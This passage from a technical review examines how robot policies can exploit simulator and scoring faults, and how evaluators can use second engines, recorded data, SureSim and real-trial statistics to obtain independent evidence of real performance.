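LingBot-VA is not a pure example of a policy trained on real data, because the audit used a version made for RoboTwin. Still, the fault caused about twice as many failures as successes. This would be expected if the policy had not learned to use the fault, since a random jolt is more likely to knock a can out of a basket than into one. Reinforcement learning in the same engine would favour throws that land in the basket and discourage placements that lead to throws that miss. The fault might then have almost no effect on the policy's score, or even raise it.

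Simulator errors that lower a policy's score can still mislead a developer comparing policies. Among five models, the original engine ranked one called HyVLA first, while the repaired engine ranked them in the same order as tests on a real robot.

Faults in the scoring can also give a policy credit it hasn't earned. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 defects in the programs that three benchmarks use to decide whether an episode succeeded. Forty of the defects count unfinished tasks as successes, and the other 21 count finished tasks as failures. One program, for example, counts a computer mouse as placed on its stand once the robot commands its gripper to open, even if the fingers still hold the mouse 21 centimetres above the stand.

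This is a wrong reward in the sense used earlier. When Song and colleagues corrected the programs, the verdict changed on up to 9.1% of a policy's episodes. A policy that imitates people will rarely stop with the mouse in mid-air, but reinforcement learning with the original program would reward a policy for stopping there.

### Choosing among policies by simulated score

Developers often save copies of a policy, called checkpoints, at different points in training. If they keep the one with the best simulated score, the optimizer's curse applies again, even if every checkpoint was trained only on real data.

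The example of the thousand policies shows how strong this selection has to be before it matters. Let σ_s be the spread of the candidates' real success rates, σ_e the spread of their simulator errors, and m_k the average highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. If the errors average zero, the winner's simulated score is too high by an average of

m_k · σ_e² / √(σ_s² + σ_e²).

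With both spreads at 5 points, as in the original example, this gives:

| Candidates compared | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance that at least one candidate uses an exploit found in 1% of policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0 points | 2% |
| 5 | 4.1 points | 5% |
| 20 | 6.6 points | 18% |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | over 99% |

A surprising share of the overestimate comes from the first few comparisons. Checkpoints from one training run behave alike, so their spreads are usually smaller. If both spreads are 2 points, the best of 20 checkpoints is overestimated by only about 2.6 points. An error of that size hardly matters to a developer who wants to know whether a policy succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, but it matters a great deal if the claimed improvement is 3 points.

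Choosing from a list of candidate policies also can't create an exploit that none of them has, whereas reinforcement learning in the simulator can build one up through thousands of small changes that each earn slightly more reward.

The measured correlation ρ between simulated and real performance can be used to estimate how much of the winner's lead over the average candidate comes from simulator error. In this example, that share is 1 − ρ², which is 17% for a correlation of 0.911 and about half for 0.7. The estimate holds only for candidates like those used to measure the correlation.

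In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) trained small policies to pick up objects and to open and close doors and drawers, using 23 hours of real demonstrations. They compared checkpoints in a simulator during training to select their policies. They also studied the simulated failures and changed how they processed the data. To make overfitting harder, they varied the simulated scenes widely and used 915 objects for the picking task.

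To check the simulator, an evaluator who didn't know the simulated results tested four checkpoints of the picking policy on the real robot. The real scores agreed well with the simulated ones. The finished policy picked up objects 83% of the time on the real robot and 80% of the time in simulation, so this amount of selection didn't visibly inflate the simulated score.

Even so, Cui and colleagues, citing earlier work by Barreiros and colleagues, warn that minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn gains on a simulated metric into real ones. The formula suggests one reason. As developers discard the weak candidates, the remaining ones become more alike in real skill, but the simulator's errors don't shrink. A simulator that could reject poor policies may then be useless for choosing among good ones. For example, if the candidates differ by 1 point in real skill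 and by 5 in simulator error, about 96% of the winner's lead is error.

### Fine-tuning in the simulator

Further training in the test simulator can make the test better or worse. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, extra training in REALM improved the ranking of policies, although it lowered some policies' scores. The researchers believe that without this training, a policy may fail in simulation merely because the images and camera positions are unfamiliar.

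The benefit depended on the number of simulated demonstrations. The researchers tried 5, 10 and 20 per task, and 10 worked best overall. They also measured whether the same variations hurt each policy most in simulation and in reality. With 20 demonstrations, this agreement was lower than before any extra training. They suspect that the policies had begun to memorize the simulated tasks and had become less sensitive to changes such as a reworded instruction. The choice of 10 relied on real results, so a developer with only the simulator could not have known when to stop.

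The policies in these experiments imitated demonstrations and received no reward for simulated success, but the demonstrations can still introduce a simulator's errors. X Square Robot generated some of its simulated demonstrations automatically and kept only movements that passed a success check in the simulator. A movement that worked because of a physics error would also pass, and a policy could learn it by imitation.

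The company's main benchmark ranks policies trained on simulated demonstrations, but the company's correlations come from a policy that had seen none. The benchmark keeps training scenes separate from test scenes, which exposes memorization. The best policy succeeded 53.9% of the time in scenes like those in its training and 34.3% in new ones. But the same simulator computes the contacts in both sets of scenes, so separating them does not protect against errors in the physics.

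### Improving against a shared benchmark

A research field can also select for a benchmark's peculiarities. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers in March 2026 alone that reported results on one simulated benchmark, LIBERO. They note that researchers choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods to those benchmarks. Each published score may therefore be the best of many attempts, and later researchers build on the methods that scored well.

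So far, this has caused little overfitting to LIBERO's particular starting positions. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the same generator, the success rates of three policies changed by less than a percentage point.

Jiang and colleagues found a larger effect on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot must complete five tasks in a row. The positions of the blocks vary in the training data but are fixed in the test. When they drew the test positions from the training range, one recent policy fell from an average of 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. Two older policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50 tasks. New sequences of tasks with the usual block positions changed the results by at most 0.11.

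SimplerEnv is a benchmark designed for policies trained on real data, but it doesn't restrict training data, so policies can also train on data from the test simulator. A large policy with broad training on real and simulated data succeeded in 92 of 96 episodes. Jiang and colleagues then trained a much smaller policy for each task, using simulated demonstrations recorded under nearly the same conditions as the test. Together, these policies succeeded in 91 of 96. A SimplerEnv score alone therefore doesn't show whether a policy learned its skill from real robots or from practice in the test simulator.

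## Which tests count as independent evidence

SimplerEnv has the same errors for every policy, but only a policy trained in it could have adapted to them. Whether a test counts as independent evidence therefore depends on where the policy was trained as well as on the test.

### Two conditions for independence

Any test measures the real score plus some error of its own:

T(π) = J_real(π) + e_T(π) + noise.

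A test's result is independent evidence about the robot if the test's errors played no part in selecting the policy and the test shares no errors with the training simulator.

The more errors a second simulator shares with the first, the more it can overestimate a policy chosen for its score in the first. In the example of the thousand policies, the winner succeeded 83% of the time in simulation and 71% in reality. Suppose the engineer tests it in a second simulator, whose errors also average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the two simulators' errors are unrelated, the second simulator gives the winner 71% on average, which is correct. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 across policies, it gives 77% on average. If they are identical, it gives 83%, the same as a fresh-seed test in the first simulator.

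The table applies both conditions to five kinds of test:

| Test | Did its errors play no part in selection? | Is it free of the training simulator's errors? |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds in the training simulator | No, apart from the luck of the old seeds | No |
| Unseen parameter values in the same engine | Only errors specific to the new values | No, it keeps the structural errors |
| A second physics engine | Yes, until someone uses it to choose or adjust a policy | Partly |
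| Recorded real data | Yes, if nobody used the recordings to build the policy or the simulator | Yes, but only for situations in the recordings |
| Trials on the robot | Yes, until someone uses them to choose or adjust a policy | Yes, for the conditions sampled |

### Moving a policy to a second engine

Roboticists call this test sim-to-sim transfer. It is cheap and puts no hardware at risk, and it can expose a serious fault.

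*VMimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) reports a clear case. InstantTrack, an open-source program, trains policies that make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid imitate recorded human movements. A perfect imitation scores 1, and a robot that falls earns nothing for the rest of the recording. InstantTrack's policies scored 0.87 in the set-up they were trained in, where the robot's body parts could pass through each other. They scored 0.75 in Lu and Chen's own engine, where body parts collide.

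The two set-ups differed in several ways, so Lu and Chen looked for the cause of the drop. When they switched on collisions between body parts in MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, and changed nothing else, the score was again 0.75. The shapes that stand in for the robot's limbs accounted for only about 0.02, and the number of solver iterations had no measurable effect. The drop therefore came from one setting, which an engineer could have found without a second engine.

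InstantTrack trained policies with these collisions switched on, and their scores levelled off at 0.89, so the collisions do not make the task much harder. The earlier policies had probably learned movements in which one limb passes through another. Lu and Chen did not run those policies on a robot, so 0.75 is still a simulated score.

Two engines can also agree because they implement the same physics. Lu and Chen's own policies scored 0.930 both in the engine where they were trained and in MuJoCo Warp. Both engines solve MuJoCo's equations for the same robot model, and their predictions for a single step typically differ by around one part in a million. The matching scores are therefore good evidence against a programming mistake in the new engine, but they are no evidence that MuJoCo's soft contacts resemble a real floor.

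### Testing in both directions

A drop in a second engine may only mean that the task is harder there. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *UniLab*, controlled for this by training a policy in each of two engines, MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim, and testing both policies in both engines. They did this for four G1 tasks, with 100 episodes for each combination. On level walking, a dance and a flip off a wall, every policy finished every episode in both engines. The fourth task, a shuttle run, gave these success rates:

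| Policy trained in | Tested in MotrixSim | Tested in MuJoCoUni |
|---|---|---|
| MotrixSim | 100% | 92% |
| MuJoCoUni | 91% | 97% |

The two policies averaged 95.5% in one engine and 94.5% in the other, so the engines are about equally hard. But each policy did better in the engine where it had trained, by 8 points for one and 6 for the other. The average gap is 7 points, with a standard error of about 2. This is expected if training selects for errors that the engines don't share. An error common to both engines would raise all four scores and leave the gap unchanged.

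The success rate also doesn't reflect smaller effects. In the wall flip, changing engines raised the average joint position error by 33% for one policy and 44% for the other, though neither policy failed an episode.

### When the second engine is at fault

In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a small quadruped, the Cyberdog 2, to walk on its hind legs in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and then tested it in another, MuJoCo. Isaac Gym's default value for rotor inertia, the resistance of a motor's spinning part to changes in speed, is zero, although every real rotor has some. The researchers kept this default in training and report that it "causes failure" in MuJoCo.

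That could mean that the policies depended on the rotors having no inertia, or that MuJoCo could not simulate the robot properly with the inertia at zero. The second explanation is more likely, because policies trained with zero inertia did not fail any of the reported MuJoCo tests when MuJoCo's value was 0.002 or 0.005 kg m². Very light joints under stiff control can make a simulation numerically unstable, and a failure of that kind would not show how the policy would perform on a robot.

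Changing the engine still affected the results. The mean squared error in the robot's turning speed ranged from 0.15 to 0.28 across the tests in Isaac Gym, and from 0.29 to 0.60 in MuJoCo. The error in its horizontal speed was slightly lower in MuJoCo. Without tests on a real robot, nobody can tell which engine's figures are closer to the robot's actual performance.

An engineer can narrow down the cause of a failure by changing one setting at a time, as Lu and Chen did, or by testing in both directions. For learned simulators, an engineer can also use Singh's check, which runs a policy already known to work.

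### Why a pass counts for less than a failure

Two physics engines written by different teams can still share errors. Engineers usually load the same description of the robot into both, including its masses, joint limits and collision shapes, so any wrong mass appears in both. Both engines may also leave out the same physical effects, such as looseness in the gears or the loss of motor strength as the motor heats up.

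*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (Poddar, McCrory and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to make a Unitree H1-2 humanoid stand up after a fall. The policy recovered in 93.4% of 10,000 trials in Isaac Lab, the simulator it was trained in. In MuJoCo, a second simulator, it recovered from all five starting poses when nothing pushed the robot. The real robot stood up in all 10 attempts, but in three of them its joints then began to oscillate rapidly and the operators intervened as a precaution.

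Poddar and colleagues attribute the oscillation to a difference in damping between the simulation and the robot. They report no oscillation in either engine, even though they consider MuJoCo's contact model closer to the hardware and had varied the joint controllers' damping by up to 25% in training. The result would also fall from ten out of ten to seven if interventions counted as failures.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a policy relies on an exploit, and she tests it in a second engine. In half of the cases where a policy relies on an exploit, the second engine has the same fault, so the policy passes there too. The second engine's own faults also make 10% of sound policies fail. A pass then lowers the chance of an exploit to 12%, and a failure raises it to 56%. The failure is stronger evidence than the pass, but it leaves a 44% chance that the policy is sound.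 If the two engines shared all their faults, a pass would leave the chance of an exploit at 20%, as a fresh-seed test does.

### Recorded real data

Recordings of a real robot contain no simulator errors, but they show what happened under some other policy. An engineer can't replay them to see what a new policy would have done next. Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, get around this by using the recordings to correct a simulator. They run the new policy in the simulator and give each step a weight:

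w = (how often the policy would be in this situation in reality) / (how often it is there in the simulator).

The average of w times the reward is then the policy's real score per step, with later steps discounted as usual. If a policy earns its reward in a situation that could never arise in reality, w is zero there and the reward adds nothing to the average.

Nobody knows the real frequencies in advance, so the method estimates the weights in two stages. First, it compares simulated steps with recorded ones to estimate how much more or less often each situation occurs in the simulator than in the recordings. Second, it searches for weights consistent with the recorded movements. Apart from discounting, the robot must be in each state as often as it starts there or arrives there from another state, and the recordings show where each action led.

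Katdare and colleagues tested their correction mostly on pairs of simulators, where one with changed gravity or a different arm length stood in for reality. The uncorrected simulator was typically wrong by 9% to 45%. On a cart-pole, the correction cut the mean squared error by a factor of about 40. On a real Kinova robot arm, it cut the error by a factor of 2.6, while three earlier methods based on recordings did worse than the uncorrected simulator.

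The recordings have to cover the situations the new policy reaches. The method's error bound grows with the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in simulation and how often it occurs in the recordings. If a policy exploits a fault in a situation that nobody recorded, that ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

The recordings must also be ones that were not used to fit the simulator. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, for example, fitted their model of the Go1's motors to recordings from the robot. Testing the simulator on those same recordings would not show how well the model predicts anything else.

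### Counting trials on the robot

Real trials meet the second condition better than any other test, but they are slow. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of real trials in research studies at 20 to 40.

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

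p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true failure rate were 5%, a run of 60 successes would happen only 4.6% of the time. A single failure in 60 trials raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate to 7.7%, and the engineer would need 93 trials in total, with no further failure, to get it below 5%. At six minutes per run, the time Kadian and colleagues needed for their navigation robot, 60 trials take six hours and 3,000 take 300 hours.

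The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 60 trials consist of five attempts from each of 12 starting positions, and all attempts from the same position end the same way. The engineer then has only 12 independent results, and the limit is 22%.

The 4.9% limit also applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled. If all 60 took place on dry floors and the robot will spend a tenth of its time on wet ones, it could still fall every time on a wet floor. The limit on its overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 4.9% + 10%, or about 14%. More trials on dry floors could never bring that limit below 10%, but a few on a wet floor could show whether there is a problem.

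A few trials are often enough to expose a large exploit. With 60 trials, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a policy that loses 23 points on the real robot will stand out, but one that loses 3 points will not.

### SureSim: correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, uses a simulator to get more from a limited number of real trials. It works as follows:

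1. Draw a large number of test situations at random, for example different objects in different places, and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the policy in all the simulated copies.
3. Choose a few of the situations at random and run the policy there on the real robot as well.
4. In each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference estimates the simulator's error for this policy.
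5. Add that average to the average simulated score, and calculate a confidence interval for the result.

With n paired situations and N that are only simulated, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ,

where Yᵢ is the real score in situation i and fᵢ the simulated one. The first sum runs over the pairs and the second over all the situations. Suppose the policy averages 0.78 in all the simulated situations, and in the paired ones it averages 0.80 in simulation and 0.70 in reality. The estimate is 0.78 − 0.10 = 0.68.

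The first term estimates −e(π) and the second estimates J_sim(π), so their sum estimates J_real(π). This is true however large the error is, even if the policy exploits the simulator. A bad simulator makes the confidence interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate.

The guarantee assumes that the situations are independent random draws from the range of conditions the engineer cares about, that the real trials are a random subset of those situations, and that the score has known limits, such as 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the interval is valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores.

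Badithela and colleagues could only approximate the first assumption. They tested with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. The additional simulated objects came from an existing library, from which the team removed those unlike anything in the real set. If the policy scored 5 points higher in simulation on the library objects than on the models of real ones, an estimate from 60 pairs and 700 additional objects would be about 4.6 points too high, and the paired trials would not correct the error.

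The method helps more when the simulator predicts individual results better. With many simulated trials, almost all the uncertainty comes from the paired differences. If real and simulated scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of those differences is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real scores, so the simulator helps only if ρ is above 0.5.

The team tested this on a Franka robot arm with two policies. One had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the test was whether it could do the same with other objects. The other was π₀, a general-purpose policy, after extra training on seven objects. The savings are relative to real trials alone, for an equally narrow 90% confidence interval:

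| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, the three easier starting positions | −0.05 | none |

For the tomato policy, adding simulated trials made the estimate from 60 real results about as precise as one from 80 real results alone. The interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, but beyond a certain point more simulation didn't help. Each real result was an average of five attempts with one object, so the 60 results took 300 attempts. For π₀, the team drew up to 50,000 simulated trials from its library, but the uncertainty in the paired differences still limited the precision.

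An engineer could in principle use SureSim with the training simulator, but a policy trained there may succeed in nearly every simulated trial. If every simulated score fᵢ is 1, the formula reduces to the average of the real scores.

### How reuse turns a test into training

A test stays independent only if nobody uses it to select policies. If a developer tries several policies in a second engine and keeps the best, the selection inequality applies to that engine's errors as well. The same happens more slowly if the developer tests one policy, changes the reward after a failure, retrains and tests again. After ten rounds, the policy the developer keeps is the one of ten that scored best in that engine, even if the optimizer never ran there.

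Every 150 updates, Lu and Chen's training program tests the current policy on all the recorded movements and finds where it falls. The program then starts 15% of the new practice episodes shortly before those falls. This is a sensible way to train, but it makes those tests part of the training. Lu and Chen calculate their published scores in MuJoCo Warp, where none of the policies they compare had trained. But the scores come from the same 40 recordings used in training, and MuJoCo Warp shares its equations with the training engine.

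Selecting the best of several policies also inflates results from real trials. Suppose a team has 20 policies that all succeed 80% of the time, and tests each one 60 times on the robot. By luck, the best will succeed in about 89% of its trials. If one policy completes all 60 without a failure, the 4.9% limit on its failure rate no longer applies, because the team had 20 chances to see such a run. A standard correction divides the permitted 5% risk of error by 20, which raises the limit to 9.5%. Lowering it below 5% would take 117 trials per policy, or 2,340 in all, with no failures by the selected policy.

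Choosing a policy by any method and then running 60 new trials on that policy alone takes much less effort. Luck in the old trials doesn't affect the new results, so the original limit applies again. New episodes in a second engine don't help in the same way, because the engine's errors are the same in every episode. A developer who used that engine to choose a policy needs a different test to check it.

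New trials in the same laboratory also share conditions with the old ones. If a team spends months choosing policies on one robot and one floor, it may select one suited to that robot's worn gears or that floor's grip. A test on another robot of the same model in another building would be more independent.

### What official rules ask for

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) contains 43 requirements and generally applies to all models and simulations that the agency and its contractors use. The requirements specify what to do and report, but not how. NASA highly recommends the standard for critical decisions, but individual programmes decide whether to make it mandatory and can adapt the requirements with formal approval. The current version separates assessing a model's capability from assessing a particular set of results.

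The standard goes back to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had hit the shuttle. The foam was about 400 times larger than anything in the tests used to validate the model. Crater predicted that the foam would go right through a heat-resistant tile. The engineers discounted this prediction because the model had overestimated the depth of damage in tests with small projectiles. They had applied a correction learned from those tests to a much larger object.

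NASA's software engineering handbook lists five validation activities under the original version of the standard: users should document their techniques, the conditions, any metrics and data sets, any studies, and the results. None of the five requires the validation data to be separate from the data used to build the model. The current version grades validation from 0 to 4. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a company's glossary entry, the top grade means that all the model's outputs compare favourably with data from the real system.

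The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in force with amendments, also addresses simulated tests. It covers the approval of fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods, so it does not apply to walking robots or robot arms. Its preamble calls for criteria to assess manufacturers' validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains" (the software used for simulated testing), and part of an annex sets out principles for judging how credible a toolchain is. Manufacturers must also report data from vehicles in use, which provides evidence from conditions that earlier tests may not have sampled.

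The European Union's general regulation on vehicle approval, 2018/858, is more specific about physical tests. Its annex *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods* requires a manufacturer's mathematical model to be "validated against the actual test conditions" with a physical test. Under the first condition for independence, one physical test can check a finished model. If the manufacturer then adjusts the model to match the result, the adjusted model needs another test.
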